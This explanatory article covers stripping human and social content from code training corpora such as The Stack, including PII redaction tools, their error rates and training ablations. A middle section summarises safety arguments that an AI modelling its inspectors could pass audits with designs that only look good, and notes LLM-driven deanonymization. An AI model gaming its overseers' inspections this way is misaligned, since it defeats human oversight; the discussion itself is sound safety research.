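# Removing human and social content from code training corpora

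## What a code corpus says about people, and why one would remove it

A code model is a language model trained mainly on programs so that it can complete, write and repair software. Its training text, called a code corpus, can run to hundreds of billions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides program code, the corpus contains much text in which programmers explain their work to each other, argue about it and apologise for it, and in which users complain. Human and social content is everything in the corpus from which a model can learn about these people. Two practical questions are whether developers can filter it out at such a scale and how much coding skill a model keeps when it learns from the rest.

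### The kinds of record

Most open-source software is hosted on GitHub, a site that stores projects together with the discussion around them. A corpus built from GitHub contains several kinds of record.

| Record | What it is | What a reader can learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | The program text, including identifiers: the names programmers give to variables, functions and classes | Habits of style; whom the program serves; sometimes a password that someone forgot to delete |
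| Comments and docstrings | Notes inside the source file; a docstring is a description attached to a function or class | Reasons, doubts, jokes, grudges, names of colleagues |
| Documentation | Manuals, tutorials, introductory pages | What the writers think their readers know and want |
| Commit | One saved change, with a message, an author and a date | Who did what, when they work, and why |
| Issue | A bug report or request, with the discussion that follows | Users' wishes, devices, routines and tempers |
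| Pull request | A proposed change, with its description and reviewers' comments | Who judges whose work, and how people criticise, persuade and give way |

The Stack v2 has all of these in some form. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, ranks the dataset family that includes The Stack v2 as the most influential resource for training code models. BigCode, an open research collaboration, built The Stack v2 from source files in the Software Heritage archive and added GitHub issues, pull requests, notebooks, documentation and about 11 million questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

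*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes issue threads in which every event carries the author's username, a message, an action (opening, commenting, closing) and a date. A reader can use these to work out who answers whom and how long a newcomer waits. If anything, the cleaning made the threads more human. The team deleted comments by bots and treated the number of participants as a sign of quality, keeping conversations between two or more users but only short single-user threads. It then replaced each username in the remaining conversations with a counter that restarts in every conversation.

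Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, collected 124,757 issue and pull-request conversations from 340 projects and labelled 946 of them toxic, or 0.76%. "Toxic" here means rude, dismissive, mocking or hostile enough to make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. An earlier study of threads from 2012 to 2018 found a rate of about 0.6%. The 2026 sample includes only popular, active projects with a code of conduct or a locked thread, so the rate in small unmoderated projects could well differ. In about 31% of the 2026 conversations, at least one commenter addresses another by username, which gives a rough idea of how much the threads reveal about relations between people.

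Open hostility is rare, but it has a pattern that a model could learn. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) studied 2,828 projects in *The Landscape of Toxicity* and found that people who had written toxic comments before were significantly more likely to do it again. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) examined 81 toxic bug-report threads, in which the people who had filed the reports wrote 41 of the toxic comments.

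Milder emotions are harder to count. *Data Augmentation for Improving Emotion Recognition in Software Engineering Communication* (2022) reports 422 instances of joy, 310 of anger and 198 of fear, among others, in GitHub comments that two of its researchers labelled by hand. *Towards Understanding Emotions in Informal Developer Interactions* (2023) gives the size of that set as 2,000 comments, which puts fear at 9.9% of the set, though not necessarily of GitHub comments overall. *Understanding Emotions of Developer Community Towards Software Documentation* (2021) scored emotions in commit messages with a word list, a crude method that labelled one message as disgust, probably because it contained the word "stupid".

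Plain information about users seems to be much more common than abuse. Khalajzadeh, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *How are Diverse End-user Human-centric Issues Discussed on GitHub?*, read 1,244 issue comments from six projects and found that 283 (22.74%) dealt with users' privacy, preferences, language, devices, satisfaction, accessibility or feelings. One commenter, a Luxembourger living in Germany, cannot get the German Covid app from their own app store, and another reports a battery that fell from 100% to 15% in a day. The share ranged from 11.6% in one project to 64.7% in another, where the sample was only 34 comments. The researchers deliberately chose apps with many or vulnerable end users, so a library written for other programmers would probably have a lower share.

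A filter for toxic language would therefore leave nearly all the human content in place. It would also be unreliable at catching toxicity. When Rahman and colleagues gave 898 hand-labelled conversations to Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, it recognised only 101 of the 202 toxic ones, because toxicity on GitHub so often takes the form of condescension or depends on context. Anyone who wants little human content left has good reason to prefer stripping, which means deleting a whole kind of content, such as all issue threads, over searching for individual passages.

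### Privacy asks for less than safety

How much to delete depends on the purpose. Privacy requires that nobody can identify an individual from the corpus or from what the model repeats of it. The usual remedy is redaction, in which automatic tools replace personal data (names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, keys, passwords) with placeholders and leave the surrounding text. Lozhkov and colleagues say their redaction aims only to make it less likely that personal data in the corpus gets redistributed. The trained model can also expose the same data, and *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) studies attacks that try to extract training text from StarCoder2, the model family trained on The Stack v2.

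Redaction may not achieve even the privacy aim. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for trusting it by describing an attack that needs no names. A language model extracts identifying features from a pseudonymous person's writing, and a search finds candidates with similar features. The model then reasons over the best candidates to discard false matches. A related agent with internet access re-identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. These attacks worked on online profiles and conversations, not on code corpora, and a counter that restarts in every thread should make them harder because it breaks one person's writing into fragments.

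The safety goal, unlike the privacy goal, is for the model to learn little about people at all. It therefore doesn't matter whether the angry user is named. A model trained on a fully anonymous archive of code reviews still learns what reviewers approve of and what they overlook. A stray email address is a privacy failure, but the model learns almost nothing from it about how people think.

### The case for AI that does not model humans

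The safety argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a short essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They use "human model" for any model an AI system has of human preferences, or of human thought and behaviour more generally. They ask for more work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work) that does not need a human model.

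Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to audit if the system knows about people. Suppose people ask a system to design a city's transit network and inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transport and little about people, looking good is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it can pass the inspection with a design that merely looks good. To the extent that attractive bad designs are easier to find than good ones, bad designs will pass. P(good | looks good) is therefore higher when the system's knowledge is about the domain than when it is about the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a pupil who studies the material with one who studies past exam papers and whose marks, after enough practice, measure skill at exams rather than knowledge of the material.

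They admit that the system's ignorance of people does not remove the problem. Engineers who reject flawed designs and debug the system until one passes also select for whatever fools them. They consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts from outside the system and less often.

The analogy fits code rather well. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped pull requests that nobody had approved or merged. The remaining pull requests, with the reviewers' comments attached, are like a very large set of past exam papers.

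Another argument starts from ordinary programming errors. Whatever the chance that a bug leads to disaster, the worst outcomes depend on information about people. A system that pursues the exact opposite of its goal does less harm if the goal was about puzzles than if it was about human preferences. A system that has information about human psychology can also better predict which mistakes its overseers will make. As the essay puts it, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". And if a system accurately encodes people's values, outsiders can threaten those values. The essay adds two worries that are more speculative. Detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer, and they might give rise to agent-like subsystems with their own aims, though the writers think the latter adds little risk.

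They then argue against themselves at some length:

- It is unclear how to put such a system to good use. Someone must first turn a human wish into a task that makes no reference to humans, and a solved theorem does not by itself make anybody's future better.
- Tasks leak. A transit network is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.
- Explicit specifications tend to omit things people care about, and nobody knows how to automate the step from a vague request to a correct specification without modelling the person who made it.
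- Imitating human thought may simply be the best way to perform well.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim to have settled whether a system should model humans, but they hold that it should do so very well or not at all, and that its designers should decide which early.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turns the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. He cites the essay for the plan's benefits and acknowledges several weaknesses. In his view, the best such models at the limit of training would probably still have goals that set them against humans. Restricting a model to technical subjects is also not enough, because it could build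 other models that reason about more. The restriction could also severely limit the system's usefulness, although protein folding shows how valuable purely technical work can be.

His last objection, the most awkward for a safety proposal, is that a system that cannot think about humans cannot help align other AI systems with them. STEM AI might speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without improving the understanding of safety.

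Neither the essay nor Hubinger's account of STEM AI discusses code corpora. Programming is still an obvious candidate domain, because it is engineering and a machine can check many of the answers. But people wrote the code corpus, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text that people wrote. Removing human and social content makes the corpus somewhat more like the virtual world. A small example gives an idea of how much.

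### One bug fix, stripped in five steps

Take an invented app that reminds people to take their medicine. Marta Oliveira opens an issue from the account marta-ol. Since the clocks went forward on Sunday, she writes, her father's eight o'clock reminder has come at nine; he is 81 and has taken his heart tablets late two days running; this is her third report, and would they please not close it again. Dev Anand writes a fix. Jonas Weber, who maintains the project, approves it in a review, and adds that he asked Dev for a test last month and should not have to ask twice. The commit message is "Keep reminders at local time when clocks change (sorry, Marta)", and with it the record has Dev's email address and the time, 02:14 on Tuesday. A minus sign marks the line that Dev deleted, a plus sign the lines he added:

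```
  def next_reminder(patient, now):
      # Jonas wants UTC everywhere, but older users go by the kitchen clock
-     return patient.last_reminder_utc + timedelta(hours=24)
+     tomorrow = now.astimezone(patient.home_zone).date() + timedelta(days=1)
+     return datetime.combine(tomorrow, patient.breakfast_time, tzinfo=patient.home_zone)
```

The old line waited exactly 24 hours in UTC, which doesn't change for summer time. The new lines wait until breakfast time on the next local day.

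1. **Redaction.** Placeholders replace the names, the account and the email address. The model still reads about a man of 81 with a heart condition, a relative who looks after his reminders and loses patience at the third report, and a maintainer who scolds a colleague while approving his work. Anyone who pastes a sentence of the issue into a search engine may find the original thread, with Marta's account on it.
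2. **Removal of the conversation.** With the issue and the review gone, the family and the scolding disappear. The commit message still contains an apology, so a model can infer that somebody complained and that the developer felt responsible. The time of the commit suggests that he works at night.
3. **Removal of the commit message,** along with its author and date. What remains of the social life of the project is one comment: a colleague with a strong view about UTC, a developer who disagrees, and a generalisation about older users.
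4. **Removal of comments.** No opinions are left, and nothing points to an individual except perhaps the style of the code. The identifiers still give away that the app has patients, that they take their medicine around breakfast, and that they have a home time zone from which they presumably travel.
5. **Renaming of identifiers.** Meaningless letters replace the names that Dev and his colleagues chose. The names that belong to the programming language's own library have to stay, or the program stops working:

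```
  def f(a, b):
-     return a.p + timedelta(hours=24)
+     c = b.astimezone(a.q).date() + timedelta(days=1)
+     return datetime.combine(c, a.r, tzinfo=a.q)
```

Even now, a model could infer that somebody wants something to happen at the same local time every day, and that a fixed 24-hour interval did not satisfy them. No filter can remove this small fact about people and keep the fix, because the fix exists to meet that need. Kumar and Garrabrant predicted such a leak for any task that originates in human wishes.

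The fourth step removes about as much as most people would ask for on privacy grounds. Every step helps with the safety aim, but none fully achieves it. Each step also removes information that a model could learn from. The issue describes the symptom, the commit message gives the cause, and the comment explains why the obvious design is wrong for these users. From the third step on, no sentence states what the bug was, so a model has to infer it from the difference between the old line and the new ones.

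### Measuring the cost

The common measure of coding skill is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt, usually judged by running tests. If a model writes *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them pass, its pass@1 on that problem is *c*/*n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Many benchmark problems ask for a single short function. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks with versions called Lite, Verified, Multilingual and Pro, is closer to a programmer's job. The model receives a real project and, in most cases, the text of a GitHub issue, and must change the project so that its tests pass. In the invented example, the model would get Marta's complaint and the old line of code, and a test would check that the reminder still comes at eight after the clocks change.

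Removing human and social content from a corpus makes SWE-bench scores harder to interpret. A model that has never seen an issue thread may score badly because it cannot understand the issue, even if it repairs code as well as ever. The score alone does not show whether the model failed at reading the issue or at repairing the code. One way around this is to give the model failing tests in place of the issue.

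Researchers measure what a kind of content contributes by running an ablation, in which they train the same model with and without that content and compare the scores. The result is established only for the model size, data mixture and benchmark tested, and a small difference may be noise unless they repeat the runs. Removing content also shrinks the corpus, so the model trained without it must train on less text, see the remaining text more often, or train on replacement text. Each choice affects the score differently.

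The stage of training matters at least as much. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict raw text and code. Midtraining continues on a large but more selective body of data, and fine-tuning then uses a smaller number of examples of the desired behaviour. If researchers remove issue threads only from fine-tuning, the model may already have been trained on millions of them. The ablation then measures the effect of adding more threads, which can be close to zero even if the earlier ones were essential.

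A coding benchmark also measures only one side of the tradeoff, the effect of removal on coding ability. Two models with equal pass@1 may differ a great deal in what they can infer about Marta, her father and Jonas, and measuring that difference requires a separate test of what each model knows about people.

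## Redacting and leaving out: The Stack from 2022 to 2026

No open code corpus has better-documented cleaning than The Stack, and between 2022 and 2026 its makers tried two quite different methods on it. At first they kept the conversations and redacted the personal data inside them. Then Hugging Face, which had led BigCode together with the software company ServiceNow, published a third version without any conversations, and went on redacting the files. Hugging Face gives these sizes for the three versions:

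| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Everything collected | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Issues and pull requests | Included from version 1.2 | Added from a separate archive to train StarCoder2 | Left out |

### Search patterns for emails and keys

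Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, made a modest first attempt at redaction when they prepared the Python, Java and JavaScript files of The Stack for a small model with 1.1 billion parameters. They looked for email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys, and left names, usernames and passwords for later. For emails and IP addresses they used regular expressions, which are search patterns that describe the form of a string (some characters, an @ sign, a domain). For keys they used detect-secrets, an existing tool that looks for known key formats and for strings too random to be words. They replaced each email address with five random characters at example.com, and each IP address with one of five randomly generated addresses.

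Personal data is hard to detect in code because so much code looks like it. The version number 1.2.3.4 has the form of an IP address, so the team skipped any address made of four single digits unless "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters of it. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, looks like a secret key, so the team removed no keys from any file that mentions "sha" or "hash" on more than 2% of its lines. These exemptions help avoid corrupting working code, but they also let some real secrets through.

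Twelve BigCode members labelled 400 files by hand to test the search. Precision is the share of flagged strings that are personal data, and recall is the share of the personal data that the search flags. Both were above 90% for emails and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80% but recall was only slightly above 50%, and that figure is rough because the sample had only 34 keys.

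The tools found about 8.5 million items of personal data in about 64 million files, and they changed 3.3 million of those files, or 5%. At least half of the files with personal data had only one item. A few had more than a hundred, in some cases because they contained a list of email addresses.

### A detector for names

Names have no fixed form that a search pattern could describe, so to find them, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, trained a detector called StarPII (PII is short for personally identifiable information). They paid 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. Because most code contains no passwords, the team chose 7,100 files in which simpler tools had already flagged something suspicious and picked the rest at random. The workers marked 22,950 items.

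The team then built the detector in three steps:

1. They trained StarEncoder, a small model with 125 million parameters, to fill in hidden tokens in code. It saw about 400 billion tokens and so learned what code normally looks like.
2. Two older models labelled another 18,000 files, and StarEncoder trained on the labels in which those models had enough confidence. For keys and passwords this still gave too many false alarms, so the team kept only those with a word such as "auth" or "pwd" in the 100 characters before them.
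3. StarEncoder then trained on the labels that people had made. It learned to assign each token to one of six kinds of personal data or to none.

The finished detector had these scores on 4,000 test files:

| Kind of data | Precision | Recall | Redacted in StarCoder's source files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 97.7% | 98.9% | Yes |
| IP address | 90.1% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Name | 86.5% | 97.4% | Yes, if it has a space in it |
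| Password | 70.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Key | 62.4% | 80.8% | Yes |
| Username | 52.2% | 74.8% | No |

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports a single F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 90% for the detector. That figure is about right for names and IP addresses but far too high for keys, where the detector scored 70%, and usernames, where it scored 61%. The detector still did much better on keys than the search patterns, whose precision on the same test was below 4%.

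StarPII kept confusing usernames with parts of file paths and with decorators, which are Python instructions that begin with an @ sign. Li and colleagues therefore did not redact usernames in source files. A comment such as "ask marta-ol before changing this" would stay as it is.

Many code files begin with a licence header, a notice that states who owns the code and on what terms others may use it. Authors put their names there on purpose, so Li and colleagues thought these names might not need masking and had the workers tag them separately, along with obvious sample names. The detector was poor at telling the groups apart, and the team dropped the distinction. BigCode confirms in the description of its PII training dataset that it merged every subtype back into its main type. The training and test files together contain 5,145 names, more than twice the 2,477 that the workers found outside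 licence headers and samples, which is consistent with the merge. StarPII therefore learned to flag an author's name in a licence header like any other name, and the redacted corpus has presumably lost many credits that people wanted to keep.

The team replaced each email address, key, name or password that StarPII found with a placeholder for that type of item. They replaced each IP address with one of five invented private addresses, so that the code still contained an address in the right format.

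Before that, they added some rules against false alarms, including one that accepts a name only if it contains at least one space. In the invented medicine app, "Marta Oliveira" would become a placeholder, but the apology in the commit message ("sorry, Marta") and the comment about what Jonas wants would stay unchanged. Colleagues mostly call each other by their first names, so the rule probably leaves in a large share of the names in comments and commit messages.

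The detector's recall was 97.4% before that rule was applied. This figure may also be too high because the test counts a name as missed only if a worker had marked it. When the team checked 300 of the annotated files, they found that the workers had marked only 89% of the names.

Redaction takes too little computing power to be an obstacle for a company that trains on trillions of tokens. StarPII needed 800 GPU-hours to process 815 GB of text, while training StarCoderBase, the project's main model, took about 320,000. At the same speed, processing the 15.9 TB training set of The Stack v3 would take about 15,600 GPU-hours.

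### Numbered speakers

StarCoder's training data also included about 31 million conversations from issues and pull requests, which took up 54 GB, or 7% of the mix. In these conversations, the team used search patterns to find emails, IP addresses and keys, and used StarPII only for names. They also discarded every conversation that was not in English so that StarPII could find names accurately.

Lozhkov and colleagues replaced usernames in StarCoder2's conversations with a counter, as StarCoder had done. For StarCoder, Li and colleagues put each participant's number in front of their comments and also replaced usernames with these numbers wherever one participant mentioned another.

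Only people who wrote something in the conversation get a number. If Marta had tagged the maintainer in her issue and he had never answered there, his username would have stayed in the text. People on GitHub often tag someone because that person has not yet joined the discussion, so this gap is probably not small.

The numbers preserve what a model needs to follow a conversation. It can still tell that the person who complained at the start is the one who loses patience at the end, and that somebody else closes the thread. Li and colleagues did this deliberately, and it is sensible if the aim is privacy, but it achieves almost nothing for Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose.

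### What redaction costs

Nobody seems to have tested how redaction affects coding skill. Ben Allal and colleagues ran ablations on four other data filters, including one based on the share of comments in a file, but they used redacted text in every experiment. Each run took 3.1 days on 96 GPUs, and one more on unredacted text would have given at least a first answer. Li and colleagues measured how well StarPII matched the workers' labels and then trained on its output, but they didn't train a comparison model on unredacted text. This is understandable, since such a model might repeat people's passwords.

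Li and colleagues' results show that a redacted corpus can produce a good model by the standards of 2023. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, StarCoder reached a pass@1 of 33.6%, compared with 33.5% for the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of redaction, because the training data of OpenAI's model is unknown and the two models differ in many other ways.

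Redaction probably hurts a model's performance only slightly. SantaCoder's tools altered one file in twenty, usually in only one place, and no HumanEval problem depends on knowing someone's email address. Any harm more likely comes from false alarms. More than a third of the strings that StarPII flagged as keys in its test were not keys. If one of them is the expected result in an automated test, replacing it with a placeholder means the model trains on a program that cannot pass its own test. The team's rules removed some of these errors, for instance by ignoring "keys" shorter than nine characters, and the rest are probably too few to affect a benchmark score.

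Ben Allal and colleagues tested the effect of deleting whole files by training a model only on files from projects with at least five stars (a star is a GitHub user's mark of approval). The model's scores fell on all benchmarks and in all three programming languages, although the researchers had expected popular projects to have better code. The filter had removed about 69% of the text, from 268 GB down to 83 GB, so the model saw each remaining file roughly three times as often. Part of the drop may therefore come from repetition rather than from losing unpopular projects in particular. Still, setting a minimum number of stars to exclude people's private hobby projects would probably lower a model's scores.

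IBM deleted whole documents for a different purpose when it prepared the corpus for its Granite code models: to remove hateful or profane text, which its filter finds by keyword. This is cruder than redaction, since a useful file can be lost because of a comment. But it removes the whole insult, while replacing a word with a placeholder would leave most of it in place.

A keyword filter is also bound to miss most of the condescension that Rahman and colleagues' much more capable model had such trouble with. No keyword list would flag Jonas's remark that he should not have to ask twice.

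### The Stack v3: source files only

The training set of The Stack v3 contains 15.9 TB of text in 713 programming and markup languages, from 173 million repositories (a repository holds one project's files on GitHub). It has about 4.9 trillion tokens and is nine times the size of The Stack v2's training set. Hugging Face's crawler finished collecting the data on 7 August 2025. The training set contains no issues, pull requests, documentation from separate sources, or git history (the record of earlier commits).

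Leaving all this out took little work because GitHub stores it apart from the files. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues had to collect the conversations from GHArchive, a public log of events on GitHub. To rebuild a single pull request, they combined five kinds of event and then looked up the matching code in the Software Heritage archive. For version 3, the crawler downloaded one snapshot of each repository's files as of the latest commit, and these snapshots contain no discussion or history. Hugging Face therefore didn't need a detector, which could have removed other text by mistake. Not collecting issue threads works perfectly if the only aim is to keep them out.

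The text that disappeared was a substantial part of the earlier version. StarCoder2's training data had more than 900 billion unique tokens, about 550 billion of them from the source files of The Stack v2. Roughly two fifths therefore came from elsewhere, though this includes Wikipedia, mathematics and other text that has little to do with software projects.

Hugging Face's dataset description explains the omission in a "scope note", which says that "This release focuses on source code and Jupyter notebooks" (documents that mix code with text and results). Further down, it lists the missing history as a known limitation. The explanation doesn't mention safety. So the largest open code corpus without conversations came about for practical reasons, and a later release could well restore them.

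The files still contain a good deal of human content, including all comments and docstrings apart from whatever StarPII replaced. Hugging Face warns that some comments may be offensive. BigCode never meant to remove comments or docstrings. In its description of *The Stack dedup*, the deduplicated first version, it calls the natural language in them essential for uses such as generating code from a written request.

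README files, in which developers introduce their projects to strangers, also stay. Most are in Markdown, a simple format for prose with headings and links. Markdown took up 244 GB of the 1,923 GB in The Stack v2's training set, more than any other of the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list, including C++, JavaScript and Java. If its share is similar in version 3, that version would contain about 2 TB of Markdown, more than the entire training set of The Stack v2.

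Even the filters meant to remove non-code selectively keep some human writing. Among plain text files, the StarCoder2 filters kept lists of required software and files with names such as "readme", "notes", "todo" and "description", and dropped most of the rest as data. Version 3 uses nearly the same filters. For someone who wants a corpus without people in it, a developer's notes to self are about the worst text files to keep. Many projects also have a changelog, which lists what changed in each release and often thanks contributors by name, so keeping these files restores some of what Hugging Face left out with the git history.

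The redaction covers only the contents of files. Each row of the dataset also has a path containing the owner's username and the repository's name, and many people use their real name as a username. The row also gives the exact commit, so anybody can find the original on GitHub. Hugging Face has a good reason to include these details, because many licences require crediting the author. But the redaction doesn't protect developers' identities from anyone who looks up the original file. People training a model can leave the path out, but they may not want to. Li and colleagues put the repository's name in front of about one file in five so that StarCoder could use it as context.

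Many of these projects are personal. The first few rows include a portfolio, a page of best wishes for a local club, a practice exercise in building a menu bar, and a music survey with its owner's first name in the title. Hugging Face downloaded a fork (a user's own copy of someone else's project) only if it had at least five stars, but set no minimum for original projects.

Some of the remaining text may not come from people. DeepLearning.AI, which offers AI courses and news, notes in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* (2026) that a 2025 crawl contains substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped write. Those models had learned from human developers, so their comments are a kind of second-hand human content, and nobody has measured how much of it there is.

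Hugging Face also offers the full corpus of *The Stack v3*, 113.7 TB from 224 million repositories, without any redaction. Its description warns that the corpus may include emails, passwords and keys. Developers who build their own training set from this corpus have to redact the data themselves.

There is hardly any evidence yet about how well a model codes after training on version 3. The only documented example appears to be a hobby-sized model with 42 million parameters. In *VegaLM1 42M CodeCompletion*, CNWPlayer reports training it on about 2.8 billion further tokens from the new training set, or 0.06% of the total. CNWPlayer describes the output as "surprisingly nice looking garbage code" and the model's natural language skills as "basically wiped", but gives no benchmark scores. A model that small could not have coded well on any corpus. Nvidia and the software company JetBrains trained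 models on earlier versions, so a serious test may follow. It will measure the effect of leaving out the conversations only if someone also trains a second model with them included.

### An illustration: how many names survive

StarPII's recall for names sounds high, but a small share of a very large number can still be large. Nobody has published a count of the names that survive in version 3, so the following is an illustration with assumed numbers. If a corpus has *T* tokens and *r* names per token, and the detector has a recall of *R*, then

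surviving names = *T* × *r* × (1 − *R*)

The corpus has 4.9 trillion tokens. For the rate of names, StarCoder's crowd-workers provide a starting point: they marked 5,900 names, counting those in licence headers and samples, in 12,000 files of about 50 lines. At ten tokens per line, which is a guess, that makes about one name per thousand tokens. The true rate is probably lower. The team had chosen more than half of these files because they seemed to have emails, keys or IP addresses in them, and where there is an email address there is often a name. Suppose, then, that the rate is a tenth of this, 0.1 names per thousand tokens. The corpus would start with 490 million names, and at a recall of 97.4% the number left is

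4.9 × 10¹² × 0.0001 × 0.026 ≈ 12.7 million

or about one for every 14 repositories. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed recall | 0.1 names per 1,000 tokens | 1 name per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 97.4%, as in StarPII's test | 13 million | 127 million |
| 90% | 49 million | 490 million |
| 48.7%, if half of all names are single words and the rule about spaces skips them | 251 million | 2.5 billion |

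These are counts of occurrences, not people, so the author of a popular library may account for thousands of them. The bottom row matters most because the team's decision to ignore first names, made to reduce false alarms, has a much larger effect than whether the detector finds 97% or 90% of full names.

Under the same assumptions, at 0.1 names per thousand tokens, StarPII would correctly replace about 477 million names. With a precision of 86.5%, it would also damage the code by replacing some 75 million strings that are not names. The number of wrong replacements could be higher, because ordinary files have fewer names than the test files but just as many strings that resemble names. However, the rule about spaces prevents many of these errors. If every replacement, right or wrong, affects three tokens, the total is about 0.03% of the corpus. Changes on that scale seem unlikely to reduce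 a model's coding skill much.

### Removal on request

Developers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack entirely. BigCode set up a search tool, "Am I in The Stack", and a form for removal requests. Nine people had used the form by the end of October 2022, the deadline for SantaCoder's data, and BigCode deleted the 138 of their 299 repositories that were in the corpus. By the time of StarCoder, 44 people had asked for removal. Hugging Face still honors these requests for version 3 and removes the repositories before each new patch release.

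So few requests must have no effect on a model's coding skill or on what it learns about people in general. The procedure also suits owners of code better than people who merely appear in it. Marta, for example, has no repository to withdraw. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, mentions an email address where anyone can report personal data they find in The Stack, but she would first have to know that her complaint about the medicine reminder was in it.

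A request only affects future versions of the dataset. Anyone who downloaded an earlier version may still have the old files, and a model already trained on them keeps what it learned. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* calls removing specific information from a trained model an open technical problem, and gives this as the reason for redacting personal data before training.

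## Comments, docstrings and documentation: training with and without them

Hugging Face left all comments and docstrings in The Stack v3, so developers who want a corpus without them have to remove them. Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, measured comment density, the share of visible characters in comments, for ten languages in StarCoder's training data. It ranged from 12% in PHP and TypeScript to 22% in Python, and was about a sixth overall. At that rate, stripping the comments from The Stack v3 would delete around 800 billion of its 4.9 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because version 3 covers hundreds of other languages.

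A model can train on comments, read them in code that a user gives it, or write them while it works. Researchers have tested all three, but a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Finding the comments

Suppose the file from the medicine app looks like this after Dev's fix:

```
# Copyright 2024 Jonas Weber. MIT licence.
HELP = "medicine.example/help#reminders"

def next_reminder(patient, now):
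    """Return the next reminder, at breakfast time where the patient lives."""
    # Jonas wants UTC everywhere, but older users go by the kitchen clock
    # return patient.last_reminder_utc + timedelta(hours=24)
    tomorrow = now.astimezone(patient.home_zone).date() + timedelta(days=1)
    return datetime.combine(tomorrow, patient.breakfast_time, tzinfo=patient.home_zone)
```

A tool that deletes everything after a # sign would cut off the end of the help address and the string's closing quotation mark, so the file would no longer run. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a program, avoids this mistake because it distinguishes strings from comments.

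Ben Allal and colleagues needed two tools to extract comments and docstrings from Python files. They used Python's tokenize module, which splits a file into its smallest units and labels the comments. A Python docstring is an ordinary string that is the first statement of a file, class or function, so they found docstrings with the ast module, which builds a tree of the program's structure. For Java and JavaScript, where function documentation is also written in comments, they needed only Pygments, a tool that colours code for display.

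The team only wanted to measure the comments, and deleting them takes more care. Unfinished functions often contain nothing but a docstring, so a tool that removes it must insert a placeholder statement to keep the function valid Python. Song and colleagues removed comments with regular expressions, which are simpler but can't reliably tell a docstring from a long string that the program needs, such as a database query.

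Even a perfect parser labels some things as comments that are really instructions to a machine:

| What the parser finds | Example | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler directive | `//go:build linux` in Go | The compiler may try to build a Linux-only file on other systems |
| Encoding declaration | `# -*- coding: latin-1 -*-` in Python | Python may reject a file with accented letters |
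| Type comment | `# type: List[int]` in Python | The program runs, but nothing states what the variable may contain |
| Test inside a docstring | `>>> double(4)`, with the expected result below it | The project loses a test |
| Licence notice | The first line of Dev's file | The program runs, but sharing the file may breach the licence |
| Commented-out code | The old `return` line in Dev's file | Nothing breaks |

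A few broken files do little harm in a training corpus, because nobody runs most of it. They matter more if developers later use the same projects as exercises with automated tests. To prevent the breakage, the removal tool can skip a list of machine-readable forms. This doesn't reduce safety, because build instructions contain almost no information about people. Licence notices can go in a separate field of the dataset, outside the training text.

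Commented-out code is not prose, but it records a decision that somebody reversed. Many researchers consider it noise. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, dropped 106,487 examples that contained it while preparing a dataset of bug fixes, and another 20,123 with notes such as TODO or FIXME. Comment density figures like those of Song and colleagues presumably include such comments and licence notices, and so overstate the amount of explanatory prose.

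Removing comments also leaves a good deal of prose in the code. Error messages, menu text and emails that a program sends are strings, and many address users directly. A tool can't delete them without changing what the program does.

### Training on code with and without comments

In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) made an early direct comparison of training with and without comments. Their model, TransCoder, translates functions between C++, Java and Python without ever training on a function paired with its translation. It learns which pieces of code correspond partly from "anchor points", tokens that look the same in all three languages, such as digits, shared keywords and English words. Comments add many English words. The team reports that keeping comments gave better results overall, and kept them in the final training data.

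The detailed results are more mixed. The score is the share of translated functions that return the same outputs as the original. When the model may propose several translations, a function counts as solved if any of them passes. Averaged over the six directions of translation, the scores come to:

| Translations per function | Trained without comments | Trained with comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 46.4% |
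| 5 | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| 25 | 68.1% | 69.3% |

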